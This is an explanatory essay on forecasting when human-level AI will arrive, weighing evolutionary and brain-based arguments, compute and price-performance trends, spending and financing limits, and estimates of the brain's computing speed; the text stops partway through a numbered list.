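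Copying evolution directly on a computer would mean simulating the nervous systems of all the animals that have lived over about a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even another century of Moore's law would not provide enough computing. Engineers could avoid some of evolution's waste, since much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as defenses against parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. But nobody knows whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computing needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. Engineers would also need insight to decide what to leave out, and the method was supposed to make such insight unnecessary.

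Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who asks how likely it was lives on a planet where it did evolve. Because of this observation selection effect, we may learn little from our own existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so our own evolution favors neither hypothesis. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. It favors easy evolution strongly enough to outweigh evidence of a trillion trillion to one against easy evolution.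 Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

Other animals provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, despite the selection effect. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also became intelligent independently. We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their intelligence is some evidence that these abilities are not very hard to evolve.

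This evidence has limits. Nervous systems of the relevant kind may have arisen only once, through luck that all these animals inherited. The brains of crows and octopuses may also work in ways that don't scale up to human intelligence. And no other living species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented this by taking over the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the animal evidence rules out many ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, and so should make human-level AI seem more feasible, but it can't rule out extreme difficulty altogether.

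### Working out how the brain does it

Another route is to reverse-engineer the brain: learn the principles by which its circuits work, then write a program that uses them. Unlike emulation, this requires understanding, and it doesn't require a copy of any particular brain. Kurzweil thinks it is manageable because the brain's design must fit in the genome. His calculation goes as follows:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or about 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million.
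2. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he estimates that it would compress to about 50 million bytes.
3. He assigns about half of this, 25 million bytes, to the brain.
4. At 25 bytes a line, that is a million lines of computer code.

A million lines is a large program, but companies write larger ones. The compression estimate is rough, and Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* gives a figure of 23 million bytes for the whole genome. It also estimates that a list of the brain's connections would hold a million times more information than the genome. The genome is therefore too small to list them and has to specify processes that start with random connections and then organize themselves.

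The biologist P. Z. Myers objects in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is a collection of molecular tools, with rules for how cells respond to their surroundings, rather than a design for the brain. The brain takes shape as cells interact during development. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) adds that this development depends on input from the body and the environment. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers compares Kurzweil's calculation to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that Microsoft Word must be simple.

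The objection refutes the claim that 25 million bytes would be enough to build a brain. The length of a set of instructions depends on what the system following them can already do, and only a living cell can carry out the instructions in a genome. A programmer would also have to supply whatever the cell, the body and the surroundings contribute. But some of that contribution is irrelevant to thinking, and a machine could learn some of the rest, as a child does. So the built-in part of a learning system may still be fairly small. For example, nanoGPT, a program by Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code. Those lines depend on a much larger software library, much as genes depend on a cell.

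Even a compact design can be hard to find, just as a short 12-character password can be hard to guess. Myers also points out that Kurzweil never measured how much neuroscientists know, how much they need to know or how quickly they are learning. Without those three quantities, a forecaster can't derive a date from "exponential progress".

More data about the brain may not be enough either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 from the 1970s, which has 3,510 transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, mapped its connections and built a working simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at once, which no one can do with the neurons of an animal. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the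 chip's behaviors.

In one experiment, the researchers disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist who found cells that an animal needed for only one behavior might conclude that they were specialized for it, but each transistor performs a simple step that isn't specific to any game. Other methods identified a few real features, such as the clock signal that synchronizes operations, but none recovered the chip's basic organization, in which it fetches an instruction, holds numbers in registers and sends them to a unit that does arithmetic.

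The enthusiasts could still copy the chip well enough to play Donkey Kong because they knew how a single transistor behaves. People who emulate worms and flies mostly lack that kind of knowledge about neurons. The chip example also suggests that faster computers and complete recordings won't be enough to reverse-engineer a system unless the methods of analysis improve too.

### The complexity brake

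Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a broader case against Kurzweil in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought success by 2045 was unlikely.

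Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to make further progress, and their theories become more complicated. Their understanding therefore advances more slowly, even with faster computers. For example, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also reports this example.

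Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain is far more repetitive than Allen assumed, so researchers don't have to study every circuit separately. He again argued that the genome limits how complex the brain's design can be. In his exchange with Myers, he had described a module of four types of neurons that repeats about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. Myers accepts that the brain contains such repetition but argues that the differences between neurons of the same type also matter.

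The complexity brake is a good reason to doubt that neuroscientists will soon explain the brain, but a much weaker objection to building AI from scratch. Aircraft designers never had to explain every part of a bird, and Moravec used flight to make that point.

*The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a reason for doubt that applies to every route to human-level AI. Computer scientists often face problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve. Aaronson argues that they should work on easier questions first, since even great mathematicians could say little about how far they were from solving the hardest problems. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, barring some surprise.

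In a comment on the post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that Moore's law can't predict when a breakthrough will come, but he argued that the same ignorance gives no reason to think it is far off. To someone who doesn't know the solution, he said, a problem feels equally hard whether the solution is five years away or a hundred. Aaronson replied that he didn't expect AI to have a single key. He compared it to cancer or climate change, with a million small keys, each of which opens a door to more locked doors. AI's progress since then has made his guess of centuries look far too long, and the guess was weak from the start for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

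Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection to hardware forecasts with a parable about steamships. A Victorian scientist wants to know when ships will travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, he supposes that a ship must be as big as the moon to do so. He wrongly estimates the moon's diameter at 350 kilometers. The largest ship of 1858, the Great Eastern, is about 200 meters long, so ships would have to become 1,750 times longer, which is about 10.8 doublings. Assuming that length doubles every 18 years, he predicts that ships will reach space in 2052.

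The scientist did the arithmetic correctly but missed the need for rockets. A larger steamship is no closer to reaching space than a small one. If computing power were like ship length, claim (a) would be false. We can check whether it is, because AI programs have used more and more computing power for decades, and researchers have measured whether they got better.

### How much past progress followed computing

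In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022) compared performance with computing power over time in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They estimated statistically that computing power could explain 49 to 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field. They also found that performance rose steadily only when computing power grew exponentially, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain as the one before.

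These percentages probably don't measure how much of the improvement computing caused. Faster machines and better ideas arrived over the same decades, so some of the improvement that a statistical comparison links to computing may have come from ideas. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Carl Shulman says that if computing and human effort always rose together, the data couldn't show which contributed more. He recommends experiments that combine old software with new hardware, and new software with old hardware.

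Chess offers a way to compare the contributions of hardware and software. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have let a team win that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have made the computing needed to win far more than 1,000 times cheaper. By this measure, hardware contributed more. But better software was essential to reach the 2015 standard of play, because scaling the old programs that far would have been impractical. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because old software falls further behind as the required standard of play rises.

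The history supports claim (a) well. In these fields, unlike with steamships and space, more computing reliably improved results. But the programs also needed new algorithms to keep benefiting, and hardware trends don't show when those algorithms will come.

### If software is the bottleneck

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, consider what happens if the algorithms arrive later than the hardware. They start with a version of the usual hardware argument that allows two decades for writing the software once brain-level computing is cheap, which puts human-level AI before 2060. In his summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg finds the hardware premise fairly plausible and concentrates on whether the software would follow.

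Sandberg notes that computing hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggests that AI depends on rare ideas that must come one after another. A thousand people working for ten years may get further than ten thousand working for one, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. However, the billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each tenfold increase in computing brings a similar gain, as Thompson and colleagues found, a billionfold increase brings only nine such gains.

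A software bottleneck would let unused computing power accumulate, which people call a hardware overhang. Suppose a computer able to run a human-level AI becomes affordable 20 years before the right program arrives. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, the same money will by then buy 10,000 such computers. The first developers could run 10,000 copies at once, or perhaps fewer, faster ones. If the program arrives as soon as the hardware is affordable, they can run only one copy, and further growth has to wait for more computers. Sandberg therefore expects a gradual transition if the program arrives early, and an abrupt one with little time to make the systems safe if it arrives late.

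In this case, claim (b) could still be true but would have little practical use. The earliest plausible date would pass without any visible change, and AGI could then arrive at any time. Claim (c) would be false, because the date would depend on discoveries that follow no known growth curve.

William Newman, another commenter on *The Singularity Is Far*, proposed a way to check for a software bottleneck. If software is usually what holds AI back, successful new programs should often run well on much older machines. Newman thought they rarely would on hardware more than ten years old, even for tasks such as backgammon or face recognition. He granted that some ideas, such as certain error-correcting codes, had come decades late. Using Moravec's brain estimates, he expected affordable hardware within about a decade and the design within another, which points to about 2028. This forecast is claim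 (c) with a short lag, and it rests on a rule of thumb from much narrower problems.

### The route that AI has taken

The leading AI systems of 2026 come mainly from running known methods at a larger scale. They are large neural networks that learn by predicting text and then improve through reinforcement learning on tasks. Researchers developed the basic training method by the 1980s, and in 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Cheap computing then let researchers try many variations and keep those that continued to improve with scale. They did not have to reverse-engineer a brain, copy one or repeat evolution, although artificial neurons are loosely based on real ones.

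Computing has replaced a great deal of knowledge about the mind, including knowledge that Allen and Greaves expected AI to need. Engineers can train a network to write a proof without being able to explain how it does so. But they still had to learn a lot about training networks. These networks also learn human knowledge from an enormous amount of writing, which faster computers couldn't have provided.

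So far, developers have mostly used new hardware as it became affordable, so the decades of unused computing that Shulman and Sandberg feared have not built up. A different kind of overhang exists because training a model takes far more computing than running it. A cluster that trains a model at 10²⁰ FLOP/s could afterwards run 100,000 copies of it if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, developers will soon be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The automated researchers could then find better algorithms for existing hardware, and AI could improve much faster than one would predict from hardware trends.

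## Measure the hardware trend

How fast computing is growing depends on what a forecaster measures. The oldest measure is the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put this growth, known as Moore's law, at about 40 percent a year. The performance of a single AI chip has risen faster, by about 60 percent a year since 2015 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, because designers also improved the layout of chips and made them work with shorter numbers. The computing used to train the leading models has grown much faster still.

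| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Years to grow a thousandfold | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1.4 | 2 years | 20 | Moore's law | Farmer and Lafond |
| Speed of one AI chip | 1.6 | 1.5 years | 15 | Since 2015 | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance, graphics chips | 1.32 | 2.5 years | 25 | 2006 to 2021 | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance, AI chips | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 17 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
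| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 7.5 | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | 5.2 months | 4.3 | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |

Price-performance is the right curve for forecasting when a fixed budget will buy a certain computer, as Moravec did with his $1,000 machine. Training compute is better for forecasting when the best-funded developer will train a model of a certain size. The computing power sold shows how much is available to everyone for training and running models.

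Training compute also can't outgrow the supply of computing indefinitely. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the computing sold grows 2.5-fold, the largest training run's share of new computing doubles each year, assuming runs don't get longer. At that rate, a share of 1 percent would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. Developers still have some room to increase their share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, so taking over the rest would give them at most five times as much as they had.

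A forecast depends almost as much on the period chosen as on the curve. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Extending the 2023 rate for two more years would have given a forecast of 36-fold growth, when the actual growth was about sixfold. Single models can also distort a trend. Epoch AI leaves two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its training-compute trend because they used enormous amounts of computing to play games against themselves. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

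### Why estimates of price-performance differ

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed for video games. Epoch AI compared estimates of how long GPU performance takes to double and found that they ranged from about 1.1 to 4.4 years. Over a decade, the fastest rate would multiply performance by 625 and the slowest by only about five.

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The fastest rate is "Huang's law," a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. It concerns speed, not price. The slowest is a 2019 estimate by Asya Bergal for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which take up half as much space, Bergal found a doubling time of 3 years, or 1.8 years for operations that multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI thinks the 1.8-year figure rests on too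 few data points, about nine.

Epoch AI estimated the trend from 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released from 2006 to 2021. The GPUs' 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for well-known AI models, it doubled faster, every 2.07 years, but with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI suspects that part of this difference arose because AI laboratories chose better GPUs over time, not because the hardware itself improved faster.

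### Following the money through 24 chips

The newer figure of 1.49 a year comes from a different method. Instead of treating every model of chip equally, Epoch AI weighted each one by how much buyers spent on it. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculated

price-performance = (sum of performance × units sold) ÷ (sum of price × units sold)

where each sum covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The result is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending.

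In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent $32.0 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which delivered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. They spent $15.5 billion on the GB200, which delivered 1.76 times as much, and $12.6 billion on other chips that averaged about 3.0 times as much. The average weighted by spending is 2.3. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance in the last quarter of 2025 as it did then.

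Steady growth between those two quarters would have been about 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent comes from fitting a line to all twelve quarters, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Both rates combine a slow period and a fast one. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300.

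Over the same period, performance per dollar for the older H100 rose only from 0.80 to 1.00, mostly because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the switch to newer chips. The confidence interval shows how well a line fits those three years. A forecaster also needs to know how much the next few generations will improve and when they will arrive, and one big switch between generations provides little evidence about either.

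Three choices in the method also affect the rate:

- **Precision.** Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers therefore gets no credit, although developers may benefit from the extra speed.
- **Profit margins.** Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to the cost of production. Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar partly for this reason. If spending moved from Nvidia to Google, the average would rise even if no chip improved.
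- **Peak speed.** The figures come from specification sheets, and real workloads also depend on memory, networking and software. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Purchase prices also leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* notes of a similar series. The omission probably affects the estimated level of computing per dollar more than its growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant, so computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same pace.

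Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. That is a gain of about 49 percent a year, the same as the recent rate. This rough check over a longer period makes it less likely that the recent rate is a short-lived burst, though it compares only two chips, both from Nvidia.

Other long-run estimates are lower. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives a doubling time for price-performance of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which would have produced only a 12-fold gain between 2016 and 2025. The estimates cover different chips and different kinds of arithmetic, and we can't tell which will better describe the next decade, so a forecaster should use both. Over ten years, price-performance would grow 54-fold at 49 percent a year, or 16-fold with a doubling time of 2.5 years.

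### How much of training compute comes from better chips

Price-performance explains only a small part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, training compute should grow by 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures directly.

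Growth factors multiply, but their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated from its logarithm. Extra spending, a factor of 3.5, contributes 0.54 orders of magnitude, and better chips, a factor of 1.49, contribute 0.17. The unrounded values add up to about 0.72. Better chips therefore account for about 24 percent of the growth and extra spending for the other 76 percent.

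This split is approximate because the two rates cover different periods. The training-compute rate starts in 2020 and the price-performance rate in 2023. Epoch AI gives the training-compute rate a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. With the older price-performance rate of 1.32, the product would be 4.6, still inside that interval, and the chips' share would fall to 18 percent.

Epoch AI also split training compute another way, using the models with the most training compute since 2018:

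| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 0.15 | About a quarter |
| More chips | 1.69 | 0.23 | About two-fifths |
| Longer training | 1.53 | 0.18 | About a third |

These factors multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly for these models. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since developers don't always disclose all three quantities. Chips again account for about a quarter of the growth, but this is partly a coincidence, because the first calculation uses performance per dollar and the second uses speed per chip.

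Longer training runs are likely to be the first source of growth in training compute to stop contributing. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be a poor use of money, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, training runs for leading models would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by paying for more chips.

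### How far to trust a technology trend

Farmer and Lafond tested how well past growth rates predict the future. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each one, they went back to a past year, calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

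The logarithm of a technology's cost can be modeled as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Costs don't return to the old trend line after a shock, so a bad year leaves the technology permanently behind where it would have been. Forecasts are less accurate further into the future because the shocks add up and any error in the estimated drift repeats every year.

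Their formula for the variance of the error in the logarithm is

K² × A ÷ (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and θ measures how much of one year's shock carries over into the next. Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 matched the actual errors well. A model with no carry-over would have predicted squared errors only about half as large.

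Transistors show how much uncertainty this implies. Farmer and Lafond's data cover 38 years, so m is 37. The drift in the natural logarithm of cost is −0.50 a year, meaning that the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year, and K is 0.24. A ten-year forecast works as follows:

1. The expected change in the logarithm is 10 × −0.50 = −5.0. Since e⁵ is 148, the central forecast is that a dollar will buy 148 times as many transistors.
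2. The term τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7, which makes A about 32.1.
3. The variance is 0.24² × 32.1 ÷ 1.40, or 1.32, so the standard deviation is 1.15.
4. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or 2.25. Since e²·²⁵ is about 9.5, the result could be 9.5 times higher or lower than the central forecast.

The same steps give these intervals for other horizons:

| Years ahead | Central forecast, transistors per dollar | 95 percent interval |
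|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 times as many | 2.8 to 53 times |
| 10 | 148 times as many | 16 to 1,400 times |
| 20 | 22,000 times as many | 630 to 770,000 times |

Even with 38 years of data on one of the steadiest trends in technology, the interval for a ten-year forecast spans almost two orders of magnitude. It still excludes stagnation and a collapse of the trend, and a 9.5-fold error equals only about four and a half years of average progress. Extending a trend is therefore useful if the forecaster states the range.

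A shorter record gives a much wider interval. Epoch AI's price-performance series covers about three years. With m equal to 3, the term τ²/m for a ten-year forecast would be 33 instead of 2.7, so the interval would be at least 1.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, even if the yearly shocks were no larger. The formula is also less accurate for such short records.

The true uncertainty may be larger than these intervals suggest. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies that had become cheaper over the whole period of their data, so they dropped nuclear power, for example, because its cost had risen. A forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will become cheaper. They also found some evidence that forecasts more than 11 years ahead were too optimistic on average, although they had less data at that range.

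Using a different kind of trend doesn't help much. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total number of units made, rather than to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster should therefore gain little extra confidence when they agree.

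None of these tests covers spending, which accounts for most of the growth in training compute. A company can cut its budget in a single quarter, but chipmakers rarely lose a cheaper way to make chips. During the long stall Moravec described, AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, which shows that budgets can shrink for decades while price-performance improves. The limits on spending therefore deserve at least as much attention as the limits on chips.

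### What could slow the chips

Transistors can't shrink forever because they are made of atoms. Epoch AI's overview describes current manufacturing as approaching the scale of individual atoms. Price-performance can still improve after shrinking stops, through better layouts, cheaper manufacturing or lower profit margins, but each of these gains also has a limit.

For example, developers have nearly used up the gains from shorter numbers. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats for AI have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 bits, and the three halvings needed to reach 4 bits made chips about eight times faster. Only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit, and a model may not work well with numbers that short.

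Thermodynamics sets a more distant limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation. If the circuit erases a thousand bits in each operation, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the chip uses more than 300,000 times that.

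Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32 percent a year. At that rate, chips would take about 46 years to reach Landauer's bound. Engineers will almost certainly face other obstacles first, such as current leaking through very small transistors. The bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle use less energy. Landauer's bound is therefore no reason to expect a slowdown over the next one or two decades, though the size of atoms may be one.

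### What could slow the spending

However much buyers spend, production of AI chips can grow only as fast as the slowest supplier allows. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Their fast memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features on chips.

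Since mid-2024, the record for the power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt, but efficiency has not improved fast enough to stop electricity demand from rising.

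Large data centers take about two years to build, so a forecaster can partly check the trend against projects already under way. As of November 2026, the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, about 2.5 times as much, by January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would quadruple by then, so keeping up with the trend would take a larger site than Hyperion.

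Spending has kept rising quickly so far. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft had lowered its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering computing capacity, which suggests that supply was limiting its spending more than money was.

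Individual AI developers are increasing their spending even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that computing spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Companies increasingly have to borrow to sustain this growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." The Bank thought this made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread.

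Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank also estimated that their debts and other commitments, including some off their balance sheets, exceeded $4 trillion. It warned that this financing could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. Investors' expectations had recently changed quickly, when companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November, though prices partly recovered.

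The Bank described a vulnerability but did not predict a crash, and it expected the financing needs of AI businesses to increase further in 2027. Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. Borrowing therefore justifies a wider forecast range, but not yet the assumption that spending will stop growing.

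In the longer run, the size of the economy limits investment in hardware. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If this investment grew 84 percent a year, it would exceed US GDP in seven or eight years. Its growth has to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

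Some analysts already expect slower growth. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce projects capital spending by nine large cloud companies to grow 106 percent in 2026 and 60 percent in 2027. If training budgets also grew by 60 percent a year and price-performance by 49 percent, training compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year. A thousandfold increase would then take eight years instead of a little over four. If budgets stopped growing, it would take about 17 years.

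## Estimate how much computing human-level intelligence needs

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster must also know how much computing human-level intelligence needs. The human brain is the only system known to have that level of intelligence, so forecasters usually start by estimating its computing speed. Their estimates run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, though most fall between 10¹³ and 10²².

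Researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right program and enough memory. They can't simply count the brain's FLOPs, because the brain doesn't add and multiply decimal numbers.

### Scaling up from the retina

One approach is to pick a piece of nervous tissue whose job researchers understand, find a program that does the same job, and scale up to the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye:

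1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina. Each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's work therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should need 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

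Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He grants that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The scaling in step 3 is poorly justified. Moravec scales by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would give 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of his estimate, and nothing in the method justifies choosing one ratio over the other.

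Step 2 may instead make the estimate too low, because the retina may do more than detect edges and movement. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells fire in response to natural images. These networks use at least 10 million FLOP/s per cell. If each of the million output cells needed its own network, the retina alone would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But these networks may use more computing than the retina's job requires.

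Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had special chips that processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. If so, the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supports the estimate.

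But nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's true figure were 10¹⁷, his efficiency would be about 1 in 33,000, and it is hard to say why that would be less plausible. People can be far less efficient than that at tasks their brains did not evolve for. Moravec (1998), in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, puts human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second, although he rates the brain at 100 trillion instructions a second.

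A more basic objection is that the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. Signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, from the light-sensitive cells toward the optic nerve. Neurons in the cortex also do some kinds of processing in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, that don't happen in the retina. A cubic millimeter of cortex might therefore do much more computing than a cubic millimeter of retina.

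Estimates based on other tissues are similar. Kurzweil got 10¹⁴ calculations a second from a program that locates sounds as the auditory system does, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum that needed 10⁸ calculations a second for 10,000 neurons. The engineer Eric Drexler compared the brain with AI systems for recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating text, and concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough. All these estimates could be too low, because the programs may not do everything the corresponding tissues do.

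### Counting synapses and spikes

Most estimates start instead from the brain's own signals. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses. The most thorough estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its central calculation is short:

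1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all.
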